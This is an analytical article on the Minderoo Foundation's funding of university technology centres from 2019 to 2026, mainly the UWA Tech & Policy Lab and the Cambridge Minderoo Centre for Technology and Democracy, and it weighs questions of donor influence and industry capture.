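# The Minderoo Tech &amp; Policy Lab and the Minderoo Foundation's network of university technology centres

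## The Minderoo Foundation's technology programme, 2019 to 2026

The Minderoo Foundation is an Australian charity that the mining billionaire Andrew Forrest and Nicola Forrest founded in Perth in 2001. It funds work on modern slavery, early childhood and the oceans, among other causes. By 2020 it also had a programme called Frontier Technology, which dealt with the power of large technology companies. That year it committed A$20 million to programmes at five universities in Australia, Britain and the United States, a group it called the Tech Impact Network. The Minderoo Tech & Policy Lab at the University of Western Australia (the UWA lab) was to lead the network. The lab has since dropped the foundation's name and says it has no ongoing affiliation with the foundation. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at the University of Cambridge (the Cambridge centre) received a new gift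 of £3 million in July 2026.

The Minderoo Foundation changed its strategy twice between 2019 and 2026, which helps explain what happened to the five programmes it funded.

### The foundation and its money

The foundation's money comes from iron ore, through Andrew Forrest's mining company Fortescue. Forrest built the company and still owned 37 per cent of it in 2024, according to Reuters' *Australian prosecutors drop billionaire Forrest's case against Meta* (2024). Fortescue dividends and the businesses of Tattarang, the Forrests' private company, support the charity, according to its annual report (Minderoo Foundation, 2021). It held A$2.6 billion in assets in the year the report covers. The founders gave A$400 million in 2017 and A$520 million in 2020, according to Wikipedia's *Minderoo Foundation*. In June 2023 they gave A$5 billion in Fortescue shares, which raised the endowment to about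 A$7.6 billion, as Business News reported in *Forrests look to 2030 for Minderoo*.

Spread evenly over five years, the A$20 million for the university network comes to A$4 million a year, or about 3 per cent of the A$136.1 million that the foundation spent in the year to June 2022. A share of that money can pay for most of the staff at a small research centre in a law school or humanities faculty, so the centres had much more at stake than the foundation did.

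The foundation's first listed work on AI was in 2019, when it backed the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing in setting up a "Track II" dialogue on AI and national security. Track II talks are unofficial and held between experts rather than diplomats. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an early 2025 overview of its work, the foundation credited the talks with aligning American and Chinese terms for military AI. It added that the two governments later agreed that humans, not AI, would decide on the use of nuclear weapons, but it offered no evidence beyond the order of events that the talks contributed to this agreement.

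Frontier Technology was one of eleven initiatives that the Minderoo Foundation was running in 2021. Its stated aim was to tackle the "power imbalance between global technology companies and the communities they serve". Minderoo argued that the law had fallen behind. Billions of people used a few companies' products, the harms ranged from health misinformation to the manipulation of vulnerable young people, and a patchwork of national laws had let the companies write their own rules. The initiative promised to work for transparency, accountability and rights, and it began funding universities early on as one way to do this.

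### Five universities and three themes

The UWA lab opened in August 2020. Its director, Julia Powles, had also designed the network, which had three themes. The other recipients were the Cambridge centre and programmes at three other universities. The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) hosted the Minderoo Initiative on Technology and Power, and New York University hosted a sister programme, the Minderoo Initiative on Technology and Society. Oxford gave out small grants through the Minderoo-Oxford Challenge Fund in AI Governance. All five programmes carried the donor's name. Social TV's *Minderoo Foundation launches $14 million global 'Tech Impact Network'* described the A$20 million as "initial grants" and reported that the network had five years to "incubate" research and reform.

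The first of them was called "Tackling lawlessness", although much of the conduct it addressed was legal. Cashman (2021) explained in *How the "Future Says_" Initiative is Working to Hold Big Tech Accountable* that many practices in the industry are legal only because nobody has yet written the rules. The UWA lab led the work on this theme. In its first outside projects, Kimberlee Weatherall at the University of Sydney was to study new private law remedies, which people can use against a company that has harmed them. Will Bateman at the Australian National University took on public law, which governs what the state may do, and the Australian Academy of Science took on the handling of data in professional sport.

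Powles made the case for this theme in much stronger terms in the University of Western Australia's *New tech and policy lab to tackle biggest challenges* (2020), arguing that no jurisdiction had the laws, policies and institutions to govern the technology sector effectively. That claim depends on what counts as effective governance. The European Union's data protection regulation had applied since 2018, so a sceptic could answer that Europe's problem was weak enforcement rather than a lack of laws, and would want to fund regulators before new legal theory.

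"Empowering workers" covered the dangerous, insecure and often invisible jobs that keep digital products running. Cashman's example was content moderation, the low-paid work of screening lewd material so that users never see it. Sarah Roberts, who co-directed the UCLA programme, argued that companies hide this workforce because they do not want users to know about the process. At the launch, the foundation also released *AI @ Work*, a report led by Gina Neff, who was then at Oxford and later became director of the Cambridge centre.

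The remaining theme, "reimagining technology", was the loosest. It was based on the idea that people put up with the technology they have because they cannot picture anything else. Planned projects included Indigenous approaches to data ethics and work on collective privacy, which treats privacy as something that a group can hold as well as an individual. Powles wanted the arts involved too. In the University of Oxford's *Minderoo-Oxford Challenge Fund in AI Governance launched*, she said that the field needed theatre and poetry as well as scholars of history, labour and language. Failure is hard to define for a theme like this, so researchers have a lot of freedom but the funder has very little to measure when the grant runs out.

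A public campaign called Future Says_ ran alongside the research. In March 2021, Cashman described it as having two parts: the university network, and a group of academics, entrepreneurs and researchers called "Playmakers". The Playmakers, who included some of the industry's harshest critics, were meant to give communities ideas and tools for taking power back from the big platforms. New York City's welfare services used a predictive system whose workings were secret, and it had affected the family of one Playmaker, Khadijah Abdurahman. Abdurahman wanted activists, technologists, data policy experts and legal scholars to redesign such systems together. Other Playmakers argued that Google's search engine is best understood as an advertising business, in which the highest bidder can buy a place at the top of the page.

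So from the start the foundation funded scholars and campaigners in the same programme, and it is reasonable to ask whether its main aim was research or campaigning.

### Industry capture, and who else can capture

Fiona David, the foundation's research chair, explained the reason for the network at its launch. The foundation had looked at work around the world on the social and ethical side of digital technology and AI, and had found what she called "a massive problem of industry capture". Industry capture means that the companies under study influence the research through grants, access to data that only they hold, or the prospect of a job. A scholar who depends on a company for any of these has a reason to choose less critical questions, even if nobody at the company asks for them. David said the field lacked support for experts and activists who had been "unflinching" in their analysis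 of the industry, and better connections between them.

The mechanism is plausible, though David's statement included no figures for how much of the field companies were funding. But the same mechanism applies to a billionaire's foundation, whose grants also pay for jobs. David's description of the people the foundation wanted adds to the concern, because a funder that picks scholars for being unflinching critics has already selected for the conclusion and has no need to tell them what to write.

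The foundation also had ties to the technology industry. In 2021 its board included Andrew Liveris, who was also a director of IBM, and the foundation thanked Amazon Web Services in its annual report's list of collaborators and donors. Neither fact is evidence that anyone interfered with a grant, but anyone who would call an academic captured because of such a link would have to say the same of the foundation.

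The best reply is that the funders have different things to lose. A social media company that pays for research on social media can lose revenue if the findings lead to regulation. Forrest's fortune comes from the mining company Fortescue, which would lose no money from a damning study of content moderation. Oxford also described its award as a gift, meaning money for a broad purpose, usually with fewer conditions than a contract for specified research. If companies already fund much of a field, a donor with other interests makes it harder for them to steer the field as a whole.

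This seems right about the field but less convincing about any single centre. A centre that gets most of its income from one foundation has a reason to please that foundation, regardless of where the foundation's money came from. Forrest was also not neutral, since he was fighting one of the companies in court.

He brought criminal and civil cases against Meta, the owner of Facebook, over thousands of scam advertisements that used his face to sell fake cryptocurrency investments. Australian prosecutors dropped the criminal case in April 2024, Reuters reported, but his civil suit in California continued. In August 2026 the judge in that suit, P. Casey Pitts, sanctioned Meta for destroying essential data or allowing its deletion, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Meta*. Meta could still seek a dismissal by claiming legal immunity, La Nación noted in *Juez federal sanciona a Meta por destrucción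 de pruebas*.

### From research to campaigning

The foundation's 2021 annual report described a shift towards advocacy across all its work, with litigation and investment as further tools. Frontier Technology had already moved that way. It commissioned the campaign group Reset Australia to test what Facebook would let advertisers do, and in April 2021 the group found that advertisers could target children as young as 13 with advertisements for vaping, gambling, alcohol and extreme weight loss. Facebook said that it had changed its policies, but in September Reset Australia tested it again and found that it still approved harmful advertisements aimed at children. The US senator Ed Markey cited the research in a letter to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the foundation used it to push for an Australian code on children's data.

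This work was effective and quite unlike a university centre's, because the foundation chose the question and paid to have it answered with a law in mind. In California it backed the Silenced No More Act, which the governor signed in October 2021. The act stops employers from using non-disclosure agreements to silence victims of discrimination and harassment at work. Ifeoma Ozoma, a former Pinterest employee who had broken such an agreement to describe racial discrimination there, co-sponsored the act.

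The foundation also helped small publishers seek payment from technology platforms. Australia had passed a law to make platforms pay for news, but small titles had little chance of a deal on their own, and competition law restricted joint bargaining. In November 2021 the foundation asked the competition regulator to let 18 of them negotiate together, as Tech Newsday reported in *Tycoon to Aid Small Publishers Get Deals with Big Tech* (2021). An alliance of publishers and a commercial agreement with Google followed in 2022.

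By then campaigning had become the core of the programme. Minderoo Foundation's *Frontier Technology* (2022) listed shareholder activism, support for technology workers and the Google agreement as achievements. The foundation's plans covered whistleblower protection, further help for small publishers, and a fund to study the health effects of the "metaverse", the immersive virtual worlds that technology companies were then promoting. The foundation called its shareholder resolutions successful without naming a company or a vote. It still mentioned its "global network of universities" in the opening line but credited the network with none of the year's results.

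### The 2030 strategy

The second change of course was larger and affected the whole foundation. John Hartman became chief executive in October 2022, and in June 2023 the foundation outlined a strategy to 2030 that focused on communities, gender equality and oceans, but not technology. It later widened the oceans focus to natural ecosystems.

In April 2024 the foundation told staff that about 100 of them would leave or change roles. Thompson, in *Forrests' $10b philanthropic foundation to cut 100 jobs*, put this at roughly a third of the workforce. Before Hartman's time the staff had grown to more than 350, with several offices abroad, which the foundation also expected to consolidate. It wanted 70 to 80 per cent of its resources to reach beneficiaries, up from 50 to 60 per cent over the two previous years, according to Business News' *Minderoo to cut up to 100 jobs*. Late in 2024 the Forrests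 stepped aside as co-chairs, and the barrister Allan Myers, a board member for ten years, took over.

The Minderoo Foundation had assets of A$8.2 billion by the time Business News published *Minderoo maps a path with 2030 vision*, and Myers wrote in the foundation's *Impact Report 2025* (2025) that grants and donations had almost doubled in a year. If a university programme lost its funding in this period, a change in the foundation's priorities is a likelier explanation than a shortage of money.

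Alongside the three focus areas, the foundation still kept a category called Impact Missions for emerging issues and what it called existential threats. In 2024, according to Hartman's review of the year, this included humanitarian aid to the Middle East and a push for a global treaty on plastics. By 2026 the foundation had also placed AI in this category. A category designed for quick responses seems poorly suited to university research, which takes years, although the Cambridge centre's new gift shows that long-term funding was still possible.

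### AI as an Impact Mission

The foundation's recent work on AI differs from the 2020 programme in its tone and in the people it works with. In 2023 it became the main funder of a programme, run by an institute at the University of Technology Sydney, that helps corporate leaders govern AI. In 2024 it supported the institute's contribution to Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard. Late in 2025 it set up SafeAI, which brings together experts, civil society and decision-makers around what it calls a "balanced approach" to AI policy that protects people while allowing innovation.

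SafeAI has commissioned regular polling. In a survey of more than 2,000 Australians, almost two-thirds thought that AI was moving too fast and 46 per cent thought that its risks outweighed its benefits, according to the Minderoo Foundation's *8 things to know about artificial intelligence*. The foundation also reported that 69 per cent favoured strict rules even if they slowed innovation, but that question offered only minimal or strict rules, and most respondents had preferred an option in the middle.

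In May 2026 SafeAI took its experts to Parliament House in Canberra, where they met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, two other ministers and officials. The meetings produced three priorities: visible safeguards, Australian control of AI where national interests require it, and a coordinated policy across government. The Minderoo Foundation pointed out that many of these themes later appeared in a speech by the prime minister. The government could easily have reached them without help. Andrew Forrest, no longer a co-chair, spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and the foundation and Tsinghua University convened scientists, officials and industry leaders from the United States, China and elsewhere to discuss the risks of the most advanced systems. The foundation also joined the first UN Global Dialogue on AI in Geneva and planned to continue at the UN General Assembly in New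 York.

In 2020 the foundation complained that industry was too close to the research. Six years later it was inviting industry leaders to join discussions, on the grounds that progress on safety has to include the companies that build AI. Both positions are defensible, since the first concerns who studies the companies and the second who negotiates with them, but a scholar who joined because of the first might be uncomfortable with the second. The foundation also changed how it described its past work. By early 2025 it was describing the Tech Impact Network as research on "the societal impacts of AI", although at the launch the subject had been the power of technology companies, and AI was only part of it.

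### How a funder can shape a centre

A foundation can influence a university centre in four main ways without editing its drafts, and Minderoo was in a position to use all of them.

- **Choosing recipients.** UCLA announced that the foundation had "selected" its center for the network. Whoever picks the scholars has a large say in the kind of work that follows.
- **Setting themes.** The same three themes covered all five universities, and the foundation had adopted them before most of the research began.
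- **Sitting on boards.** Emma McDonald, who directed Frontier Technology in 2021 and later became acting head of Impact Missions, has a seat on the advisory board of the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge. An advisory board is a place to be heard, and usually has no power to give orders.
- **Renewing or ending the money.** The network had a five-year horizon, so this decision fell due around 2025, when technology was no longer one of the foundation's areas of focus.

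## The University of Western Australia lab: from leading the network to leaving the foundation

The UWA lab began as the network's leader, but by April 2023, just over halfway through the network's five years, it had stopped using the foundation's name. Its stated mission hardly changed after it left the foundation.

### The launch and the network's "architect"

The University of Western Australia announced the lab on 14 August 2020 with A$4.8 million from the foundation, just under a quarter of the money for the whole network. The lab belonged to the law school. Its director, Julia Powles, works on privacy, intellectual property and the law of data and AI, and had come to Perth in 2019 after 12 years in Europe and the United States. Its technical director, Jacqueline Alderson, specialises in biomechanics, the study of how bodies move. The lab also had a fund for outside researchers and planned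 to offer PhD scholarships.

The lab's job was to "coordinate and lead" the work at all five universities. The dean of the law school, Natalie Skead, called it the headquarters of the network, and the Minderoo Foundation's *Annual Report 2020* (2021) called it the "lighthouse centre" for all of Frontier Technology's research. CRASSH (2020), the humanities research centre that hosted the Cambridge programme, described a less hierarchical arrangement, calling the programme the "first node" in a planned international network. None of these descriptions includes any say over another university's budget or staff, so the lab probably had to lead by persuasion.

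The University of Oxford called Powles the "architect of the Tech Impact Network", and other evidence also suggests that much of the agenda came from academics. Powles had set up a research group on technology and the public interest after arriving in Perth. Colleagues then introduced her to Alderson, and the lab grew out of their conversations, according to the University of Western Australia's *Tackling worldwide challenges in digital technology* (2021). The choice of universities also closely follows Powles's career. She had a doctorate from Cambridge and a degree from Oxford, as UCLA School of Law's *Julia Powles* records, and had held posts at Cambridge and New York University. The lab's two flagship projects were about sport, which is Alderson's field and not one that a donor worried about Facebook would be likely to choose first.

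The foundation had its own plans for the work, and turned the lawlessness theme into the goal of increasing the number of jurisdictions with new laws and policies that effectively govern big technology companies. The Minderoo Foundation wrote that while the academics built an intellectual movement, Frontier Technology would become a "unit of advocacy excellence". The academics seem to have supplied most of the ideas and contacts, and the foundation supplied the money and a plan to campaign on the results. Researchers in that position can choose their own questions while knowing which answers would be useful to their funder.

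### What the lab means by lawlessness

The lab uses "lawlessness" to refer to Powles's claim that no country governs the technology sector effectively, which is broader than an accusation that companies break the law.

Powles said at the launch that other industries and utilities accept an obligation to respond to national rules, while technology companies operate in a "state of exception", which they have used to make enormous profits and stockpile intimate information about their users. The proposed remedy was for governments to regulate technology as they regulate everything else. The lab was particularly concerned with countries that import most of their technology, such as Australia and its neighbours around the Indian Ocean. Regulation is harder for these countries because the technology companies make their decisions abroad.

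The definition covers both missing rules and rules that nobody enforces. Kimberlee Weatherall's project on private law remedies could help with weak enforcement, since people who can bring their own claims do not have to wait for a regulator. Will Bateman's project on public law protections was about limits on government. The university gave all three outside projects the aim of making Australia a "best-practice jurisdiction" for regulating technology. The third project, on athletes' data, turned out to be mostly about a rule that organisations were ignoring.

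### The athlete-data project

In September 2020 the Australian Academy of Science set up an expert working group on data in professional sport. The foundation supported the project and the lab coordinated it with the academy. According to the academy's *Experts call for a national conversation on the use of data*, the group was to establish what data sports were collecting and prepare for later recommendations on standards and regulation. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, chaired the group, and Powles later became co-chair. The project covered the four football codes played in Australia, along with netball, cricket and basketball.

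The group had 12 members. Three came from the lab: Powles, Alderson and Jason Weber, a strength and conditioning coach who was a research fellow there. The others included lawyers, social scientists, sports doctors and Kate Starre, who had played hockey at three Olympics. The group invited submissions and surveyed the professional sport sector. Over 18 months it also reviewed the scientific evidence for the kinds of data that clubs collect, and interviewed 25 practitioners with experience of professional sport in Australia, the United States and Europe. It had planned to deliver a discussion paper early in 2021, as Sadler reported in *Sport, data, and an unspooling privacy problem*. The paper, the Australian Academy of Science's *Getting ahead of the game* (2022), came out on 13 April 2022.

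The group found that professional sports were collecting much more personal information than anyone had shown to be useful. Wearable devices and cameras record athletes' location, physiology and sleep around the clock. The information passes through cloud providers, device makers and analytics companies, and few people at a club could say where it ends up. Rachel Harris, a sports doctor in the group, told The Canberra Times that female athletes may also have to hand over details of menstruation and fertility.

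Walsh and Powles explained the scientific problem in an article for The Conversation, using soft-tissue injuries as their example. A club that wants to predict a muscle tear cannot directly measure what is happening inside the muscle, so it estimates how hard the muscles have worked from running time, distance and repeated sprints. These figures are proxies for proxies, and the co-chairs argued that no amount of machine learning could recover the missing detail. Clubs still aimed to collect everything in case it became useful, which made it easy to sell them AI products.

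The legal problem was simpler. Most of what clubs call "performance data", a category that does not exist in Australian law, is legally health information, which needs much stronger protection. An organisation may also collect personal information only where this is "reasonably necessary" for its functions. Under the federal privacy regulator's guidance, storing information in case it is needed later or collecting it because that is normal business practice does not meet this test. By that standard, much of the routine monitoring in Australian sport was probably unlawful.

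The group also worried that clubs might replace physiologists and biomechanists with data analysts who know little about the human body, because budgets are tight and the technology is fashionable. Commercial departments had begun to see athletes' information as something to sell. If supplier companies were sold or went bankrupt, the records they held would go to new owners or their fate would be uncertain. The group saw sport as an early case of what other employers might do to their staff.

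The same data can be both useless and dangerous. A sleep record can reveal a great deal about someone's private life without predicting a hamstring tear, and inaccurate data can do harm if a coach relies on it to choose a team. Clubs can reasonably object that they have to collect measurements to find out which ones help. But they can test each one on a small number of volunteers before imposing it on a whole league, and the Rugby League Players Association was already working with researchers on studies of this kind.

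The project has some weaknesses as evidence. Its 25 interviews were with practitioners, so they are a poor guide to what athletes think, although the group included former athletes and experts in athletes' rights. Walsh had told Sadler at the start that sports were "capturing more information than they know what to do with", and the group reached the same conclusion 18 months later. Several members also belonged to the professions that the paper aimed to protect from data analysts. These weaknesses don't undermine the legal findings, which anyone can check against the privacy regulator's guidance, but they are a reason to be more careful with the claim that most of the data has no proven benefit, which depends on the group's reading of the science.

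The findings also complicate the lab's larger argument. On the day of publication, Powles called athlete data collection "almost completely unregulated" in the Australian Academy of Science's *Professional athletes subjected to unjustified collection of personal data*. But the group's strongest point was that sports were not following a law that already applied to them. This counts as lawlessness under the lab's definition, but it suggests that enforcing the existing law was more urgent than passing a new one.

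### What changed in sport

The project's clearest result, published a year later, was *Best Practice Principles on Athlete-Centric Governance of Technology and Athlete Information* (Powles and Alderson, 2023), a guide for Australia's high-performance system, the government-backed institutes that prepare elite athletes. It starts from the principle that an organisation manages information on an athlete's behalf and cannot own it. Anyone who makes decisions about the information must therefore act in the athlete's best interests, much as a trustee must for a beneficiary.

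Under these principles, a coach who wants athletes to wear sleep trackers must give a purpose more specific than improving performance and show scientific evidence that the trackers serve it. If the evidence is weak, the coach must offer some other justification. The athletes must be able to refuse, withdraw their consent at any time, see the data the coach has collected and challenge decisions based on it. Powles and Alderson argued that a system that overwhelms people with consent forms has failed, and that sports bodies should settle recurring questions centrally.

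The Australian Institute of Sport and its state and territory counterparts recommended that national sporting organisations adopt the principles. This was a success for a lab less than three years old, but the recommendation carries no penalties. The principles are also addressed to institutes that already answer to governments, whereas the discussion paper was about professional leagues, where clubs and their suppliers have commercial reasons to collect data.

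It is hard to tell how much the paper caused. The lab had secured its partnership with the institutes by August 2021, eight months before the paper appeared. In The Conversation, Walsh and Powles listed the Australian Institute of Sport's programme on female athletes among the responses to their work and credited the programme with more restrained menstrual tracking. But Powles and Alderson cite guidance on menstrual tracking from 2020, when the working group was just starting. Harris, who led the institute's work on female performance, was also a member of the group, so the institute and the group could have influenced each other. Medical Xpress (2024) reported that sports bodies had been "proactive" in developing safeguards since the paper, but this is better evidence of timing than of cause.

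By August 2021 the lab had a team of 16 and had also contributed to debates on privacy reform, the sharing of government-held data and online abuse. It opposed proposals to make platforms such as Facebook responsible for policing abuse. The university credited the lab with shifting national drone policy from promoting the industry to coordinating rules on safety, noise and privacy, but named no official or document to support this claim.

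### The end of the affiliation

In *About us*, the UWA Tech & Policy Lab describes itself as a "successor entity" to the earlier, Minderoo-funded lab. It says that the foundation supported the earlier lab with "independent gift funding" in 2020 and 2021, and that neither the lab nor its researchers are still affiliated with the foundation. The lab dates its start to October 2020, when it still carried the foundation's name, and lists the same two founders, although "successor entity" suggests a new organisation.

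The lab's account gives no reason for the break and no date for the change of name. The name probably changed between December 2022 and April 2023. When the federal government appointed Powles to a committee on its robotics strategy in December 2022, Gizmodo Australia (2022) and the Australian Department of Industry's *Committee appointed to help guide Robotics Strategy* still listed her as director of the "UWA Minderoo Tech & Policy Lab". The sports principles of April 2023 used the new name and called the lab an independent research centre. The Minderoo Foundation had already thanked the "UWA Tech and Policy Lab" in its *Annual Report 2021* (2021), which gave the Cambridge centre its full Minderoo title, but that may only have been shorthand.

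In June 2023 the foundation first outlined its 2030 strategy, which left technology out of its main areas of focus. This was too late for the lab to have been reacting to that announcement. The dates of the gifts are largely inconclusive, because a university can receive money in 2021 and spend it over several years. In November 2023 the university formally recognised the lab as a University Strategic Research Centre, a status that did not depend on a donor's name.

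The lab kept most of its language. It still defines lawlessness in nearly the words Powles used at the launch, and it still wants to end the "exceptionalism" of technology companies. It now names Google, Facebook, Uber and Microsoft/OpenAI as examples. It calls its team of 20 "the Playmakers", the name the foundation's Future Says_ campaign had used for its group of critics and entrepreneurs. The lab no longer describes itself as the leader of a global project, and it has added a commitment to keep its researchers "free of external influence".

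In its 2020 report, the foundation wrote that Frontier Technology "tackles lawlessness in the tech ecosystem". A year later, it described the programme's aim as tackling "power imbalances" and no longer mentioned lawlessness. The lab kept the idea after the money stopped, while the foundation dropped it. This is good evidence that the idea came from Powles and her colleagues rather than mainly from the donor, though the foundation may have chosen to fund the work because it liked the conclusion.

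### Funders, partners and leadership

The lab now receives government, industry and university funding, including competitive national research grants. The industry funding is surprising because the network existed partly to free research from industry. The lab's summary does not name the companies, so readers cannot tell from it whether the lab might study any of them. Funding from a sports technology supplier would raise a different question from funding from a mining company or a bank.

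One major grant came from Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, under a partnership with India on cyber and critical technologies that ran from 2023 to 2025. The lab's co-investigators were Anita Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami of IT for Change, a think tank in Bangalore. The grant shows that the lab could win substantial public money for work close to its original interest in the countries around the Indian Ocean.

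The lab also kept some links from the network. It lists the UCLA center, led by Sarah Roberts, and the Center on Race & Digital Justice, led by Safiya Noble, as collaborators. Its listed partner at Cambridge is Jatinder Singh's Compliant and Accountable Systems Group rather than the Cambridge centre, although Powles sits on the centre's advisory board. In Australia it works with the University of Melbourne's Centre for AI and Digital Ethics and with a lab at the Australian National University led by Kathryn Henne, who had been in the athlete-data group.

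It is less clear who runs the lab today. In July 2026 its website still described it as "founded and led" by Powles and Alderson. But Powles had moved to Los Angeles a year earlier to become executive director of a joint institute of UCLA's law and engineering schools, according to UCLA School of Law's *Julia Powles joins the Institute for Technology, Law and Policy* (2025). The institute still listed her in that post in August 2026, and UCLA describes her role as the Perth lab's founding director as a past job. Unless Powles kept a role in Perth that UCLA does not mention, Alderson is the only founder still leading the lab.

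In 2020 Powles had presented Western Australia as a good place from which to rein in the technology monopolies. When she joined UCLA, she said the "most exciting and essential work" in the field was in California.

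## The Cambridge centre under Gina Neff

Unlike the UWA lab, the Cambridge centre kept both the foundation's name and its money. Its first five years of funding were due to end in 2025, and a new gift followed in July 2026. The gift came with a move to a Cambridge institute that works closely with business. In 2021 the centre's new director had promised to put democratic values ahead of corporate interests.

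### Before the Minderoo money

John Naughton, who writes the Observer's technology column, founded the centre in 2020 with Steven Connor, then the director of the humanities centre CRASSH. Naughton describes the foundation's support as "generous five-year funding". As in Perth, the academics were working on the subject before the foundation funded them. Naughton helped to direct a CRASSH project on conspiracy theories and democracy from 2013 to 2018, and in 2014 he and the political scientist David Runciman began a two-year project there on technology and democracy, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Professor John Naughton*. CRASSH told donors in its fundraising brochure *Expanding the Conversation* (2021) that the new centre built on the conspiracy project.

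Recruitment also began before the network's public launch. In June 2020 Cambridge Digital Humanities (2020) advertised for an executive director, with interviews planned for September and funding for the post until February 2025. But the centre did not hold its formal launch until September 2021, when it announced that Gina Neff, a sociologist at the Oxford Internet Institute, would take the job.

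Neff's language that day was as strong as any Powles had used. In the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Professor Gina Neff appointed to lead the Minderoo Centre* (2021), Neff said that big technology businesses had become a major threat to democracy and the planet, and that the centre would "campaign for fundamental change globally". Andrew Forrest contributed a statement about the "harmful and abusive impact" of technology.

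Neff had also worked with the industry. The announcement mentioned that Neff's team had won a Webby award for an educational website, the A to Z of AI, but left out that the site was part of Google's AI skills training. The Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership's *Professor Gina Neff* includes that detail. On a literal reading of the foundation's complaint about industry capture, this work would count against Neff, although it clearly had not made Neff cautious about criticising the companies.

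### What *AI @ Work* found

Neff's part in the network began a year before the Cambridge job, with *AI @ Work*, the report that the foundation released at the launch. Neff, McGrath and Prakash analysed more than 400 news, academic and industry reports from January 2019 to May 2020, looking for cases where AI had run into problems in workplaces. They grouped the problems under integration, reliance and transparency.

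Integration problems arise when a tool that works in the laboratory is used in a workplace that isn't ready for it. Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease was 90 per cent accurate in the lab. In clinics in Thailand, nurses had to take pictures quickly and in poor light, and the system rejected many of them because it had learned from high-quality images. Mount Sinai Hospital in New York had a similar problem with a system that used chest X-rays to predict the risk of pneumonia. It worked well there but performed poorly at other hospitals. The system had learned to recognise pictures from portable X-ray machines, which Mount Sinai's doctors used for their sickest patients.

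Reliance problems come from trusting a system too much or too little. Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool that discriminated against women, and most critics blamed the training data, which came from a mostly male workforce. Neff and colleagues also drew attention to the tool's design. According to some Amazon engineers, it rated people from one to five, like products on the company's website, and was meant to find the top five CVs and reject the rest, however close the decision.

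Neff and colleagues used the term "transparency problems" for problems of hidden labour. The Indian start-up Engineer.ai advertised that its AI would help customers build 80 per cent of an app in about an hour, but human engineers were doing the work. Workers in countries such as China, India and the Philippines also did much of the data labelling for AI out of sight.

Because the report looked for failures, it can show how AI goes wrong but not how often. It also relied heavily on other people's journalism. Its account of the technology is out of date, since its example of an advanced chatbot was Facebook's Blender. The point about integration is less dated because it concerns the workplace as much as the software.

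*AI @ Work* (Neff, 2020), a summary for the Oxford Internet Institute, asked companies to be open about the data they used and to let people question the systems they worked with. It also asked journalists, scholars and activists not to oversell AI. These recommendations were mild by the network's standards and did not include new laws, which were Powles's main concern.

### Cambridge's themes and the network's

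According to the University of Cambridge, the centre started out aiming to counter public ignorance about technology, study the future of work, look for ways to reduce technology's environmental damage, examine trust and accountability in the industry, and find creative uses of technology that could revive democracy. By March 2022 it had reduced these five aims to four themes: public understanding, work, the environment and trust.

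Cambridge's focus on work matches the network's theme of empowering workers almost exactly. Its focus on trust and accountability overlaps with "tackling lawlessness", but Cambridge's wording allows for remedies other than law. Its aim of finding creative uses for technology corresponded to "reimagining technology", and is the only one of the three that disappeared as a separate theme.

The centre's themes of public understanding and the environment had no equivalent among the network's themes. The first clearly suited Naughton, and the centre planned to strengthen technology reporting with the Financial Times, the Guardian and Observer, and The Economist. The environmental theme weakens one defence of the foundation, that a mining fortune has nothing to lose from research on technology, because a study of the environmental harm from making phones and data centres eventually leads back to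 mines. The centre still took up the subject. In autumn 2021 Naughton led a team that made a short animated film about the emissions from making smartphones, which placed responsibility on manufacturers rather than buyers.

These aims also affected whom the centre hired. When Cambridge Digital Humanities advertised a five-year research post, applicants had to show how their work connected with these aims. The aims were broad enough to leave plenty of choice, and most would have made sense at CRASSH without Minderoo.

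### Safety by design and the Online Safety Bill

The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy got its first big opportunity to influence policy in autumn 2021, when a committee of MPs and peers was examining the draft Online Safety Bill, the British government's plan to regulate harmful online material. The committee's chair, Damian Collins, and its clerk asked the centre to host a workshop with them, according to the centre's *Annual report 2021-2022*.

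The subject was "safety by design", the idea that companies should build protection into a product from the start instead of removing harmful material after it has spread. In October, 32 people met for two hours. They included committee members, officials, academics, and representatives of the regulator Ofcom, charities and private companies. The discussion showed that parliamentarians knew little about the effects different groups expected from the bill. The centre then submitted a report as written evidence.

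The committee acknowledged the workshop near the start of its report. The centre says the committee also adopted many of its recommendations, including clear definitions of harm, clarity about the regulator's powers, and a role for marginalised groups in drawing up codes of conduct. Other witnesses may well have asked for the same things, so it is hard to know how much the workshop influenced the report. Still, the centre had the committee's attention after being formally open for only a month.

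The centre continued to work on the bill for the next two years. In 2022 it ran two workshops on software that uses AI to make fake nude images of real people. Much of this abuse did not meet the criminal standard, despite the harm to victims, and the centre published proposed amendments to the bill. It also campaigned for researchers to have a right to data from online platforms, and coordinated a letter to the government from 20 academics and campaigners.

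The campaign for data access is directly relevant to industry capture, because a legal right of access would mean that no researcher, with or without a generous donor, had to rely on a company's goodwill. Such a right could do more for independent research than another gift to one centre.

### The police facial recognition audit

The centre's best-known early project examined whether British police were using facial recognition lawfully and ethically. Evani Radiya-Dixit, a visiting fellow, drew up minimum legal and ethical standards for police forces in England and Wales, turned them into a scorecard, and applied it to three police deployments. All three failed, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Annual Report 2022-2023*. They lacked many of the known practices for using large data systems safely.

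The Guardian reported the audit first, in October 2022, and other newspapers followed. Fraser Sampson, the government's commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, joined the panel at the launch, and the National Police Library took a copy. This shows that people in policing noticed the audit, but not that any force changed its practices.

The audit's results depend on its standards, which Radiya-Dixit both wrote and applied. A failing score is not a court ruling, although the Guardian's headline called police use of the technology "unlawful". Radiya-Dixit had consulted groups ranging from campaigners such as Liberty and Privacy International to the College of Policing. The centre published the scorecard separately, so a police force that disagrees can apply the same test and show where its answers differ.

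### A bill for the trade unions

The centre's work on employment involved more campaigning. In 2023 it joined the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions, in a project to produce a bill on AI in the workplace. The TUC commissioned the bill and lawyers drafted it. Neff co-chaired the advisory committee of legislators, academics, unions and charities, and the centre's staff ran its administration. In its *Annual Report 2023-2024*, the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy promised to keep campaigning with the TUC after the bill's launch in April 2024.

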